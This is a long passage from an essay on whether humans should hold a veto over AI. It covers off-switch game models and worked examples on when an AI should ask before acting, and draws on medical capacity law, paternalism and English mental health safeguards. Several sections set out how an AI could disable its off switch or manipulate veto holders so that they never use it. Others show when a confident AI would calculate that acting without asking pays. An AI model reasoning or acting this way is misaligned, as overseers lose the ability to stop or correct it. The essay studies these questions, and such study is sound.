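Neither position gives everyone affected a veto. A commander who approves an air strike is exercising human oversight, but the people it hits have no say. Similarly, Anthropic wants Claude to stop when people with the proper authority tell it to, and they may not be the people its actions affect.

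### The off-switch game

A veto is useless if the AI can disable it. A robot told to fetch coffee can't do so if it is switched off, so it has a reason to disable its off switch even if nobody programmed it to preserve itself. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple model to work out when a robot would have a reason to leave the switch alone.

In the game, the robot's goal is to do what is best for a human, but it is unsure what that is. It has three options:

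- act at once, without giving her a chance to intervene;
- propose the action and wait, so that she can allow it or switch the robot off;
- switch itself off.

The robot's action may be good or bad for the human, and switching the robot off is worth zero to her. Suppose she always allows good actions and stops bad ones. Then the robot never does worse by waiting for her decision, because she stops it only when stopping is better for her. If the robot assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad, waiting is strictly better, even when the probability that it is good is very high.

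*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates the case for a veto with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. As far as Rob knows, the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, there is a 60% chance that she will approve, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average. Asking is therefore worth 18 on average.

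The argument requires the robot to be uncertain and the human to be a good judge. A robot that is sure what the human wants has a reason to wait for her decision only if she never makes a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a lone toddler to preschool, and think it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch. The car knows what it has to do, and the toddler cannot tell whether it is driving badly.

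They also give a formula for cases between these extremes. Suppose the robot's beliefs about the action's value form a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the robot's next best option is then:

advantage of waiting = σ² × S − |μ| × C

*S* measures how much more likely the human is to allow the action as its value to her rises, and *C* is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. A very uncertain robot therefore has more reason to wait, especially for someone whose decisions closely follow what is good for her. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any robot beliefs and any pattern of human error.

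Designers could make the robot defer more by making it less certain than its evidence warrants. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes the robot less useful, and that the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from.

### When asking is worth it

Suppose an AI is considering a treatment for a patient. It estimates a 90% chance that the treatment is worth +10 to her and a 10% chance that it is worth −20, while doing nothing is worth zero. The value of treating her without asking is:

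0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7

Now suppose the AI asks her first, and she judges correctly with probability *q*. If the treatment is good, she accepts it with probability *q*. If it is harmful, she wrongly accepts it with probability 1 − *q*. The value of asking is:

0.9 × *q* × 10 + 0.1 × (1 − *q*) × (−20) = 11*q* − 2

If the patient is always right, asking her is worth 9, while treating her without asking is worth 7. Asking is better only if *q*, the probability that she is right, is more than 9/11, or about 0.82. If she is right 70% of the time, asking is worth 5.7, so by the AI's own estimate it is better to treat her without asking.

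The AI therefore has less reason to ask her as her understanding declines, and also as its own confidence grows. With the same payoffs, if the AI puts the risk of harm at *p*, the probability that she is right has to exceed (1 − *p*)/(1 + *p*) for asking to be better than acting. At a 25% risk of harm, she has to be right more than 60% of the time, and at a 1% risk, more than 98%. An AI that is very confident for reasons nobody else can follow would therefore have very little reason to ask.

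Neth finds the same problem in the hotel example. If Rob is confident that the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90, asking Alice first is worth 40.5 and booking at once is worth 40. If more than about 1.2% of Alice's answers are misleading, Rob does better not to ask. An answer could mislead him because he mishears it, or because Alice is lying or deceiving herself about what she wants.

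Neth imagines an AI with a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If the AI was confident enough in the plan and doubted that people's answers reflected what they really wanted, it would go ahead without asking. Neth thinks people would really want the AI to defer to them in this case.

### Insurance against the AI's errors

So far the example has taken the AI's estimate for granted. Suppose the AI is wrong, and the real chance of harm is 50%. Treating the patient without asking is then worth:

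0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−20) = −5

Asking the patient who is right 70% of the time is worth:

0.5 × 0.7 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.3 × (−20) = 0.5

Giving a veto to a patient who seemed too unreliable to ask turns an expected loss of 5 into a small gain, because the veto protects her from the AI's error.

When the AI's estimate is right, having to ask this patient lowers the value from 7 to 5.7, a loss of 1.3. When the AI is wrong in the way described, asking improves the result by 5.5. The requirement is therefore worth having if the AI is this badly wrong in more than about 19% of cases. If the AI has also underestimated the harm, so that a bad outcome is worth −200 rather than −20, the threshold falls to about 2%.

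An AI that fully allowed for its own mistakes would often ask people before acting, even if it didn't have to. An overconfident AI would not, so people cannot leave it to the AI to decide when the veto applies. In a recent example of such overconfidence, a Claude model treated real computer systems as simulated despite strong evidence that they were real.

This also answers Bentham's Bulldog, who compared a human veto to a beginner's veto over Magnus Carlsen's moves. The beginner's veto is a bad idea because everyone knows how well Carlsen plays. If people could not tell whether Carlsen or a reckless amateur was choosing the moves, a veto might be worth having even if it lost some games.

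### Should robots obey?

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a series of orders. The robot tries to learn from them what the person values, and may disobey an order that seems mistaken. For example, a self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in snow, but not let a child switch to manual driving by accident.

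"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proves that if a person sometimes gives the wrong order, a robot with an accurate model of her does better than one that always obeys. The best possible robot always obeys only if she never makes mistakes. In simulations, the robot eventually gained more from disobeying people who made more mistakes, but it learned more slowly from them because their orders revealed less about what they wanted.

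The results changed when the robot's model was wrong. If the model left out something the person cared about, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. For example, an AI might know that a patient wants a long life without pain but not that she also wants to live at home. It would then treat her refusal to go into hospital as a mistake. If the model included things the person did not care about, the robot obeyed more than it needed to but still did better than a blindly obedient one.

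Milli and colleagues suggest how a robot could notice that its model is incomplete. The robot starts by obeying every order and counts the orders that no preferences allowed by its model could explain. If there are many, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should "err on the side of obedience" for now.

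### An AI that knows more than the person it asks

In the original game, the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and shows that an AI can then have a reason to avoid its off switch even when the human is perfectly rational.

In their example, a woman wants an AI to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs the old or the new operating system, and only the AI knows which system the deletion program was written for. If they match, she gains 3 on the old system or 5 on the new one. If an old program runs on the new system, it fails and she loses 1. If a new program runs on the old system, it crashes the computer and she loses 5. All four combinations are equally likely.

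If the AI always asks, the human's best policy is to refuse on the old system and agree on the new one, for an average gain of 1. They do better, with an average gain of 1.75, if the AI asks only about new programs and runs old ones without asking, since old ones can do little damage.

Garber and colleagues also prove that if the AI knows everything the human knows, it can do as well as possible without ever asking. A far more intelligent AI might come close to this on medical facts, but it would still have a reason to ask a patient how much pain she could bear, unless it could predict that too. Giving the human more information does not always help, because it sometimes makes the AI ask less.

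Other models include the downsides of asking. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), an AI learns from experience when to act on its own and when to ask. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) includes cases in which a human cannot distinguish good proposals from bad ones and may shut down both, so asking can do more harm than good.

These results concern when an AI that shares people's goals has a reason to ask them, and leave open when people are entitled to be asked. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) likens deference by AI to a doctor deferring to a patient even when confident that the patient will choose wrongly. The doctor defers because the decision is the patient's, not because asking has the highest expected value. People who want a veto on these grounds want the AI to stop even when it calculates that going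 ahead would be better.

Giving the AI a different goal might achieve this. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) describes a robot designed to preserve people's ability to achieve their goals. Where possible, it would make binding commitments about how it will respond to commands, because people can plan better when they know what it will do. One such commitment could be to stop on request.

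### A veto that nobody uses

An AI could also leave the off switch working but make sure that nobody presses it. Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that even an AI with a good goal might do this. If it regards the goal as settled and does not expect humans to correct its mistakes, the possibility that they will stop it is only an obstacle. An AI that promotes human welfare would have no reason to kill the people who control the switch, but it could influence them so that they never use it. This need not harm anyone, but the humans would then have authority over the AI only in form.

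The risk of manipulation is greater when only a few people hold the veto. Suppose a committee of 100 can stop an AI that serves 100 million people. The committee is only one in a million of the people whose welfare the AI adds up, so even if manipulation made its members much worse off, the total would barely change. If everyone affected held the veto, the harm from manipulating the veto holders would count for more in that total.

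Clark accepts that people disagree about how many real AI systems would treat their goals this way. An AI that is unsure of its goal has a reason to keep the veto working, as in the off-switch game, provided people are reasonably good at using it. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that if the human makes mistakes, the robot will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain.

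### What the ants lose

A veto can also prevent an AI from giving help that people badly need. Conitzer, whose seventh memoir imagined a council that guesses what ants would want, begins with six simpler arrangements, each with its own rules for how humans may help the ants:

| Memoir | What the humans may do | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everyday tasks, such as building bridges and killing anteaters | They never learn about disease, and colonies collapse |
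| 2 | Anything that gives them the satisfaction of protecting ants | They farm anteaters and release them beside colonies so that they can kill them |
| 3 | Study the world, but help only in the old ways | They identify a deadly fungus, but do nothing new about it |
| 4 | Inform the ants, without intervening | They can tell the ants where food and predators are, but cannot explain infection |
| 5 | Only acts that ants can recognise | They lead infected ants away from the colony, but may not use an antifungal |
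| 6 | Anything that leaves the ants' way of life unchanged | They fill other planets with laboratories to protect the ants, which stay on Earth |

In the fourth and fifth memoirs, the restrictions cost many ants their lives. The humans know what is killing the colonies, and in the fifth they could try to develop a treatment, but it is too far beyond what an ant could understand. The second memoir is a reason to have restrictions anyway. When the humans have more freedom, some of the anteaters they release eat many ants before being killed. The ants would be better off without the humans, but they cannot grasp what an anteater farm is.

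The rule in the fifth memoir forbids both the antifungal and the anteater farms because no ant could recognise either. It may not even prevent all the abuses. Conitzer suggests that the humans might lead ants towards an anteater just for the satisfaction of killing it at the last moment, which is an act the ants recognise.

The sixth arrangement gives the humans much more freedom to fight disease, but it permanently fixes the ants' way of life. The ants might have liked to live on other planets in slightly different nests, but the rule forbids the humans to change the nests. Conitzer grants that people might accept missing such opportunities, as long as they admit what they are giving up.

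A human veto would usually do less harm than the rule in the fifth memoir. That rule forbids everything the ants do not recognise, while a veto stops only what people refuse. People accept drugs whose chemistry they cannot explain, and they can understand that a drug will probably save their lives. An ant cannot understand even that much about an antifungal. The harm from a human veto depends on how often people would refuse help because they did not understand it.

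### When refusals are uninformed

Suppose the patient in the worked example has no idea whether the treatment is good and decides by tossing a coin. Asking her is worth 3.5 if the AI's estimate is right and −2.5 if the real chance of harm is 50%. Both values are half the value of acting without asking. A completely uninformed veto therefore halves the AI's effect, whether good or bad, so it still protects people if the AI would otherwise do more harm than good.

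However, people rarely refuse at random, and are more likely to refuse something painful, frightening or strange. A veto therefore protects them well against harms they can see or feel, since they can object to pain without understanding the AI's reasons. But they may also refuse a strange treatment that would save them, or accept a familiar one whose harm appears only years later. Like a cat's struggle at the vet's, their refusal shows that something is wrong for them at the time, but not whether the treatment is worth it.

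For a veto to work, people must at least know what the AI is about to do to them, because they cannot refuse what they don't know about, as with medicine hidden in food. The ants in the second memoir see an anteater and then see the humans kill it, so they would probably want the humans to stay. But a veto only lets people stop things, so it would not have helped the ants in the fifth memoir get the antifungal, which the humans were not allowed to offer.

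Stopping an AI can also be dangerous, although the off-switch game treats switching off as a safe option worth zero. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* gives the example of a powerful AI that manages a city's electricity. If it let one person shut it down, many others might suffer or die. A veto is easier to justify when an action mainly affects the person refusing, such as an operation on her own body, than when her refusal also affects everyone else.

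Even a badly informed refusal can protect what Enoch calls sovereignty, because the patient still has the final say over her body. The AI can also offer a refused treatment again next month with better evidence, whereas it may be unable to undo a treatment that turns out to be harmful. But if she will die before then without the treatment, a mistaken refusal cannot be undone either.

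## Whether rules made for patients and children apply to competent adults

The cat, the three-year-old and the man in psychosis all lack decision-making capacity. Doctors presume that an adult has it unless there is good evidence otherwise, as Fogal and Schwan note in *Ditching Decision-Making Capacity*. Most people facing a far more intelligent AI would still have capacity, but would be less able than the AI. The comparison with medicine therefore depends on whether being less able than someone else is a kind of incapacity.

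### The gifted and the average

In a 1979 article, the philosopher Daniel Wikler discussed people with mild intellectual disability. Many can keep a job and run a home with some help, but the law often restricted their freedom to marry, sign contracts or have children. The usual justification was that they were less able than other people to foresee the consequences of their choices.

Wikler pointed out that if greater intelligence entitles average people to control people with mild intellectual disability, it also entitles gifted people to control average people. A gifted adviser might make better decisions about an average man's savings, but hardly anyone thinks this allows the adviser to take control of the savings. Average people who want to restrict others therefore need a justification that doesn't also apply to themselves.

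Wikler answers that competence has a threshold. Anyone with enough of the abilities ordinary life requires, such as handling money and keeping appointments, is entitled to run their own life, and having far more ability gives nobody a stronger claim. Similarly, a racing driver would avoid some accidents that an ordinary motorist would not, but may not seize the motorist's steering wheel. Wikler returned to the subject in *Cognitive Disability, Paternalism, and the Global Burden of Disease* (2010), which has a section on the relative and threshold conceptions of competence.

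Extra ability usually helps, so the case for a competence threshold cannot assume otherwise. Estlund denies that knowing best makes someone the boss, but he allows an exception in *Epistocratic Paternalism*. He thinks taking charge is plausibly justified if one person's competence is low enough and the other would do enough better. If both conditions are necessary, an AI's superiority could never justify taking charge by itself, because it does not make people any less competent. However, it is hard to say how low "low enough" is without comparing people to the AI.

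Some writers deny that competence always protects a person's choices, even in medicine. Culver and Gert argue in *The Inadequacy of Incompetence* that doctors may overrule some patients who are competent by many standard definitions. In *A New Normative Defense of Hard Paternalism*, Pope would also allow interference with autonomous choices, but only if seven conditions are met. If preventing enough harm can justify overruling a competent patient, an AI that foresaw more harm than any doctor could overrule people more often. A competence threshold therefore protects people from a superior AI only if these writers are wrong or such exceptions stay rare.

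### Two rights within competence

Bromwich and Millum (2026), in *The Separate Grounds of Competence*, argue that competent people have two rights that philosophers usually treat together. One is the power to permit things that would otherwise wrong them, such as surgery. The other is a claim against others interfering, for their own good, with their decisions. Bromwich and Millum think the power requires only the capacity to value things, while the claim requires the capacity to be responsible for one's decisions.

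Bromwich and Millum describe Medhi, a man with moderate dementia who has given blood for years and takes pride in helping people. He cannot remember the difference between giving blood and giving plasma for long enough to compare them, so he would fail the usual test of capacity. They find it implausible that someone else would have to consent to his blood donation. But they think it reasonable to stop him from deciding whether to join a risky drug trial, because he wrongly believes that the drug will cure his leukaemia.

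On this account, ordinary adults would keep both rights even if an AI were far more capable than they are. They would still value things, and people remain responsible for their decisions even when someone smarter would have chosen differently. A man who gambles away his savings, for example, is responsible for the loss even if an economist would have kept the money.

The argument is weaker for decisions whose effects no human can foresee. Capacity is specific to a decision, so if nobody could understand the choice between two plans for cooling the climate, every adult might lack capacity for that choice. This still wouldn't entitle the AI to make it, because people who cannot judge a decision may be able to decide who should make it, as patients do when they choose a surgeon.

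### If life became too difficult

How much ability people need depends partly on how society arranges daily life, as Wikler recognised. Someone who cannot follow a complicated loan agreement may manage well where the law requires simple ones. Simpler rules would let more people run their own lives, but those who benefit from the complicated ones would lose something, so where to set the threshold is partly a question of fairness. Guardianship can also be limited, and *Competence, paternalism, and public policy for mentally retarded people* argues that this can give people more freedom without removing the protection they need.

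The world could also become too complex for most adults to manage. Schrag (1977), in *The Child in the Moral Order*, imagined a civilisation where this had happened and most adults were like today's children. A few farsighted people might foresee that the others would bitterly regret their choices about diet or resources and restrain them, just as parents make a reluctant child go to school. Schrag noted that the law already treats adults a little like children when it forbids them to buy powerful drugs without a prescription.

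He could find no relevant ability that clearly separates adults from children at about the age of majority. Most six-year-olds can walk and talk well, and many adults may never master the formal reasoning that psychologists associate with adolescence. He still wanted to keep a firm boundary. He called this a gamble, but thought most adults would do better running their own lives than trusting rulers to be benevolent, since rulers would lack a parent's natural sympathy and would probably exploit them. An AI that knew better and was reliably kind would change those odds, but people would first need good evidence that it was both.

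Wikler later considered what would happen to civil liberties if many people enhanced their minds and others did not. In *Liberalism and Human Genetic Enhancement*, Bognar (2025) examines a similar case, in which the government of a free society offers everyone safe genetic enhancements, but many people refuse because they distrust science and the state. Over time, their descendants fall behind in health and intelligence. Bognar thinks both groups could still have equal civil liberties, as healthy and unhealthy people do now. He also thinks officials should not treat an irrational refusal as evidence of incompetence, because this would soon lead to coercion.

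One objection is that such equality would not last, because the enhanced would gradually acquire the best jobs and most of the political power. Bognar takes this seriously but sees no easy remedy, since a government could prevent that outcome only by restricting choices that people are entitled to make. He adds that the unenhanced might dominate instead, if politicians exploited their distrust to win power.

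If a company filled daily life with contracts that only an AI could follow, it could not fairly use people's confusion as a reason to put the AI in charge, because it could instead simplify the contracts or give people advisers. This argument does not apply to difficulties that nobody created, such as a new disease that spreads too fast for human officials to respond.

### Mill's exemption

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill rejected paternalism towards adults but allowed it towards children and towards people in what he called "backward states of society", whom he compared to minors. He wrote that despotism was a legitimate way to govern "barbarians" if it aimed to improve them and succeeded. Mill had worked for the East India Company for 35 years, and British officials often defended their rule over India in similar terms.

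Courts and diplomats also used the language of guardianship to justify taking land and power. A treaty of 1867 forbade further transfers of Kiowa, Comanche and Apache land unless three-quarters of the adult men agreed. In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), the US Supreme Court called the tribes "wards of the nation" and held that Congress could override the treaty. In 1919 the Covenant of the League of Nations placed former German and Ottoman territories under the "tutelage" of "advanced nations", on the grounds that their peoples could not yet stand by themselves "under the strenuous conditions of the modern world".

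The adults in these territories could manage the ordinary tasks of their societies. The conquerors chose a different test, decided who had passed it, and benefited for as long as they judged that people had failed. This is a strong reason not to let an AI's owners, or the AI itself, decide when people are too incompetent to govern themselves. It doesn't discredit guardianship in general, since small children do need guardians.

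Mill's own test was whether people were "capable of being improved by free and equal discussion". People could still learn from discussion with each other, as colonised peoples plainly could, even if an AI's reasons were incomprehensible and it could not improve their views by discussing those reasons with them. This counts against the argument that nobody dealing with such an AI would pass Mill's test.

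### Permission to act for reasons one cannot follow

Unlike a cat, a competent adult can authorise someone to act for reasons she does not understand. A woman who needs a new heart valve may not know why her surgeon prefers one kind of valve to another. But she knows that he will open her chest and that she could die, and she hopes to climb stairs again without losing her breath.

Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp, in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, call this an "autonomous authorization". The patient gives the surgeon the authority to carry out his plan, rather than just going along with it. They distinguish this from institutional consent, which means following the rules set by a hospital or the law. A patient who signs a consent form without realising what it is has not authorised anything, even if the form meets those rules.

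A competent adult's permission covers only what she agreed to. In *Mohr v. Williams* (1905), a Minnesota surgeon had permission to operate on a woman's right ear. While she was unconscious, he found that her left ear was in worse condition and operated on that one instead. He operated skilfully, but the state's Supreme Court held that he had needed her consent.

Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Positive Alignment* that an AI could help people much as an expert does. They point out that a client hires a lawyer or doctor for better judgement than her own but keeps the final choice, an arrangement they call "scaffolded autonomy". The comparison works well if the AI can honestly tell her what it will do and what might go wrong, but no human could give her a second opinion on the AI's reasons if humans can't understand them.

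### Instructions for a future self

People can also give instructions in case they become unable to decide. Under England's Mental Capacity Act 2005, an adult can refuse a treatment in advance, and doctors must respect the refusal after she loses capacity. To refuse life-sustaining treatment, she must put the refusal in writing, sign it before a witness and state that it applies even if her life is at risk. She can withdraw a refusal while she still has capacity. The refusal does not apply if there are good reasons to think that something she did not foresee would have changed her decision.

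Such instructions may conflict with what the person later enjoys or wants. Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student described as one of the happiest people he had ever known. Dworkin supposed that, years earlier, she had signed a directive refusing treatment for any other serious illness. He thought doctors should respect the directive because it expressed her view of her life as a whole. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser disagreed, partly because people are poor at predicting what their life with dementia will be like.

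A person who makes a self-binding directive goes further by asking others to use force. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* (Potthoff, Finke and colleagues, 2022) defines such a directive as advance consent to involuntary admission and treatment during a future crisis. Dutch law has provided for these directives since 2008 (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023, *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*).

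In the British survey by Tania Gergel and colleagues, *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, 719 of 932 respondents with bipolar disorder (77%) thought a self-binding statement was a good idea, while 90 (10%) did not. The true level of support may be lower, because only 5.6% of the people on a charity's mailing list completed the survey or its version for carers, and the question began by telling respondents that some people thought such statements were a good idea.

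Supporters knew at least as much about compulsion as opponents did. Among respondents who explained their answers, 36% of supporters had been detained, compared with 25% of opponents. One supporter who had given staff permission to detain them wrote, "It gives back the power to me." Of the 65 opponents, 26 said their thinking was valid when they were unwell, and 33 had practical concerns, such as a plan becoming out of date. One opponent with a controlling family was afraid of being bound to a plan forever.

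Supporters mostly wanted doctors to overrule them because illness distorts their thinking, which fits the threshold view of capacity. They did not suggest that anyone who reasons better than they do may overrule them at any time. This limits what the survey can show about AI, because someone who approves an AI's plan on Monday and rejects it on Tuesday may have full capacity on both days and simply have changed her mind.

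### When an AI resists a stated wish

Laukkonen and colleagues leave open when an AI may, for the sake of a user's long-term flourishing, "constrain, redirect or resist" what he says he wants. They also ask what should happen if the AI's view of his good conflicts sharply with his actual preferences. They do not settle who has the standing to define flourishing, or who is accountable when such a system fails.

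The answer should depend partly on whether the user has stated the long-term goal himself. Suppose a man tells an AI to block gambling websites for a month, then at two in the morning asks it to unblock them. If the AI makes him wait until breakfast, it is following his earlier instruction. Laukkonen and colleagues call this kind of help "consented guidance" and contrast it with "technocratic imposition", in which somebody else defines or enforces the goals. An AI that blocked the sites for a man who had never mentioned gambling could appeal only to his hypothetical consent.

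Even the man who asked for the block probably still has capacity at two in the morning. A short delay is therefore easier to defend than a block he can never remove, especially as he may have changed his mind for a good reason that the AI does not know about.

### What valid authorisation would require

People authorising an AI would have to define its task narrowly enough to tell whether the AI had exceeded it. A patient could tell it to "adjust my insulin within this range", since she and her doctor can see the dose, but "do whatever is best for my health" would be too broad. She would also have to know the worst effects she was risking, even if she could not follow how the AI chose each dose.

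Authorisation should also expire, because people's circumstances and values change. Suppose, to invent a figure, there is a 2% chance each year of a change that would make someone withdraw her permission if she thought about it again. The chance that this has happened at least once after *n* years is:

1 − 0.98ⁿ

This comes to about 18% after ten years and 45% after thirty. Asking her again every year would give her a regular chance to reconsider, though she might renew out of habit.

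She must also be able to withdraw permission before it expires. Mill gave adults great freedom to make their own mistakes, but he denied that they could validly sell themselves into slavery, because this would end the freedom that justified respecting their choice. Permission for an AI to ignore all of someone's later refusals would be objectionable for the same reason. A narrower promise, like the gambling block, gives up much less freedom. Withdrawal can't always take effect at once, since a surgeon cannot safely stop halfway through an operation, but the AI could stop at the next safe point. If an action is irreversible, the AI should ask for consent to that particular action rather than rely on a general permission.

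### Dissenters and future people

A patient can authorise an AI to adjust her own insulin, but not her neighbour's. If the neighbour lacked capacity, a surrogate might give permission for him. Competent adults normally have no surrogate unless they appoint one. Even if most patients like an AI doctor, they cannot consent for a patient who doesn't, and he can keep his human doctor.

He could not opt out so easily if an AI ran the electricity grid or altered the climate. Governments already make such decisions for people who voted against them, and might claim the same authority to use an AI. John Locke argued that people tacitly consent to a government by living in its territory. David Hume replied that this was like saying a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep consents to the captain's authority by staying, when he can leave only by jumping into the sea. Elections and courts give dissenters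 some ways to resist without leaving. They would need similar ways to contest the AI's actions to avoid being dominated.

Developers have begun to consult the public about how AI should behave. Laukkonen and colleagues describe a project in which about a thousand people, chosen to represent the wider population, helped write principles that Anthropic then used to train a model. OpenAI also surveyed more than a thousand people worldwide and changed some of its rules for model behaviour in response, but rejected other proposals as too risky. A company can learn from such exercises what many people want and what it has overlooked. But nobody had appointed the participants to consent for everyone else, and OpenAI still decided which of their views to accept.

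People not yet born cannot authorise anything. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that "the earth belongs" to the living, and calculated from mortality tables that every law should expire after 19 years. Madison replied that some decisions, such as taking on debts to win a war of independence, also benefit later generations, and that making every law lapse would cause dangerous uncertainty. An AI's mandate could expire while most other laws stayed in force, which would avoid much of that uncertainty. But if a later generation had never learned to run its hospitals or power stations without the AI, it might have to renew the mandate even if it did not want to.

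## How well the safeguards for patients without capacity work

A competent adult can tell a surgeon what he may do to her and can change her mind. The man in psychosis can refuse an injection, but his refusal doesn't bind the hospital, so the law relies on other people to check his doctors. Most legal systems combine several safeguards, each aimed at a different mistake:

| Safeguard | What it should catch |
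|---|---|
| Capacity assessment | Doctors overruling a patient who can decide for himself |
| Independent second opinion | A treatment that is wrong for him, or too much of it |
| Tribunal or court | Detention without good grounds |
| Advocate | Objections he cannot put clearly, or does not know he may make |
| Least restrictive option | More force or confinement than he needs |
| Time limits | Detention that goes on because nobody has reconsidered it |
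| Asking again on recovery | Doctors still deciding for him once he can decide |

### One patient under English law

England's main law on compulsory psychiatric treatment is still the *Mental Health Act 1983*. Parliament passed a large reform, the *Mental Health Act 2025*, but only a few of its sections took effect in February 2026. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Mental Health Act resources* gives no date for the rest.

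Suppose the man in psychosis is in an English hospital. Two doctors have examined him, and an approved mental health professional, usually a social worker, has applied for his detention. The hospital may hold him for up to 28 days to assess him, or up to six months to treat him. The doctors must find that he has a mental disorder serious enough to justify detaining him for his own health or safety or to protect others. Unlike doctors who want to treat a physical illness without consent, they don't have to find that he lacks capacity.

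For the first three months, his psychiatrist may give him medication without his consent, but she should still ask for his consent. Priory's *Consent to Treatment or Treatment Requiring a Second Opinion under Section 58* (2025), the policy of a private hospital company, requires her to assess his capacity, seek his consent before giving any medication, and record his answer. When he refuses, saying the drug is poison, she records his refusal and the staff inject him anyway.

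He can also ask for an independent advocate, who helps patients understand and use their rights, according to Nottinghamshire County Council's *Understanding the Mental Health Act 1983*. The advocate could help him explain that the last drug made his hands shake, or help him apply to a tribunal. But a man who thinks the staff are poisoning him may not trust an advocate they introduce.

The tribunal consists of a judge, a doctor and a lay member with relevant experience. It must release the patient unless it is satisfied that there are still grounds to detain him. It has no power over his medication, so if he loses, his injections can continue.

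If a patient is still in hospital after three months and cannot or will not consent to medication, his psychiatrist needs a certificate from a second-opinion doctor. This is an independent psychiatrist appointed by the Care Quality Commission (CQC), England's health and care regulator. If the patient regains capacity, the certificate lapses and his psychiatrist must ask for his consent again. Even then, a second-opinion doctor can authorise medication he refuses.

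The 2025 Act would tighten most of these steps. Doctors could detain someone only if serious harm might otherwise result. The first period of detention for treatment would last three months, with a second opinion due after two months. If a patient with capacity refused medication, the hospital would need a "compelling reason" to overrule him, which the Act defines as having no suitable alternative, or none that he accepts. The hospital would also need a second opinion from the first dose, except in some emergencies.

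The same protection would cover a valid refusal made in advance. Daniel, the patient whose directive ruled out haloperidol but accepted olanzapine, could then expect his psychiatrist to use olanzapine if it was suitable.

Ireland has also passed a new law, the *Mental Health Act 2026* (2026), which gives courts a larger role in deciding about treatment without consent. On 18 June, the Irish Statute Book listed the whole Act as not yet commenced. Kelly (2024), in *Ireland’s Mental Health Bill 2024*, argued that an earlier draft's reliance on two levels of court and a separate capacity law would be "clinically impracticable" and would in effect deny seriously ill people their rights. He has a point, since a safeguard that takes weeks can harm a patient who needs treatment within days.

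### What the reviews change

English hospitals recorded 52,731 new detentions in 2024/25 (NHS Digital, *2024-25 annual figures*). In the same year, second-opinion doctors completed 10,851 reviews with a recorded outcome. They approved 79% of treatment plans unchanged, changed 17% slightly and 3% significantly, and issued no certificate for 2% (CQC, *Monitoring the Mental Health Act in 2024/25*). Two years earlier, they left 76% unchanged (CQC, *Monitoring the Mental Health Act in 2022/23*).

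Psychiatrists may usually prescribe sensibly, perhaps because they know a colleague will look at the plan. Or second-opinion doctors may trust them too readily. The approval rate can't show which explanation is right. CQC could find out more by including some invented plans with known errors among the real ones and counting how many the second-opinion doctors catch.

Some evidence suggests that problems get past the safeguards. Hospitals must report on treatment that a second-opinion doctor has approved, and about one in five of the 3,758 reports in 2024/25 needed following up. In some cases, the panel checking the reports wanted assurance that patients on high doses of antipsychotics were getting extra physical health checks. Some of these problems may have arisen only after the doctor approved the treatment.

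Some patients never get a second opinion. Hospitals cancelled 27% of requests, most often because the patient had already been discharged. CQC warns that these patients may have been treated without valid consent for their whole stay. Among detained patients, Black patients waited 21 days on average for a second opinion, compared with 16 for White British patients, and CQC does not yet know why.

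Tribunals seldom release people either:

| Patients | Released by tribunal | Not released | Share released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detained for assessment | 621 | 5,185 | 10.7% |
| Detained for treatment and other unrestricted patients | 421 | 8,761 | 4.6% |
| Restricted patients, mostly offenders | 589 | 1,380 | 29.9% |
| All | 1,631 | 15,326 | 9.6% |

The overall share was about 10% the year before, according to CQC's *Monitoring the Mental Health Act in 2023/24*.

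In 2024/25, clinicians discharged 9,323 patients who had applied to a tribunal but not yet had their hearing, nearly six for every patient the tribunals released. Many had probably just got better, but having to defend a detention in front of a judge may also make psychiatrists think harder about whether it is necessary. Tribunals may therefore lead to the release of more people than they discharge themselves.

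Patients have less chance of getting CQC to investigate a complaint. In 2024/25 it received 2,552 complaints and investigated eight, upholding seven at least in part. It expects hospitals to try to resolve complaints first, so it did not simply ignore the others.

The duty to use the least restrictive option seems to be working badly for children. Among hospital patients under 18, the rate of restrictive interventions, such as physical restraint, more than doubled in two years. It reached a monthly average of 375 per 1,000 days spent in hospital, compared with 66 for patients aged 18 to 24. A few children may account for many of these interventions, and hospitals may have become better at recording them.

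### Whether assessors agree about capacity

A patient's protection often depends on whether someone has correctly judged their capacity. Fassassi, Bianchi and colleagues (2009), in *Assessment of the capacity to consent to treatment in patients admitted*, studied 195 patients at a hospital in Lausanne, 38 of whom were unconscious or so impaired that they plainly could not consent. A senior psychiatrist judged that another 14 lacked capacity. Experienced clinicians identified only eight of those 14, so the other six may have given invalid consent. The clinicians wrongly doubted just five of the 143 patients with capacity. The numbers are small, and the psychiatrist could have been wrong about some patients.

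Assessors agree much more closely when they use a structured interview. *The Greek version of the MacArthur competence assessment tool for treatment* reports excellent agreement between clinicians who used one to rate psychiatric patients.

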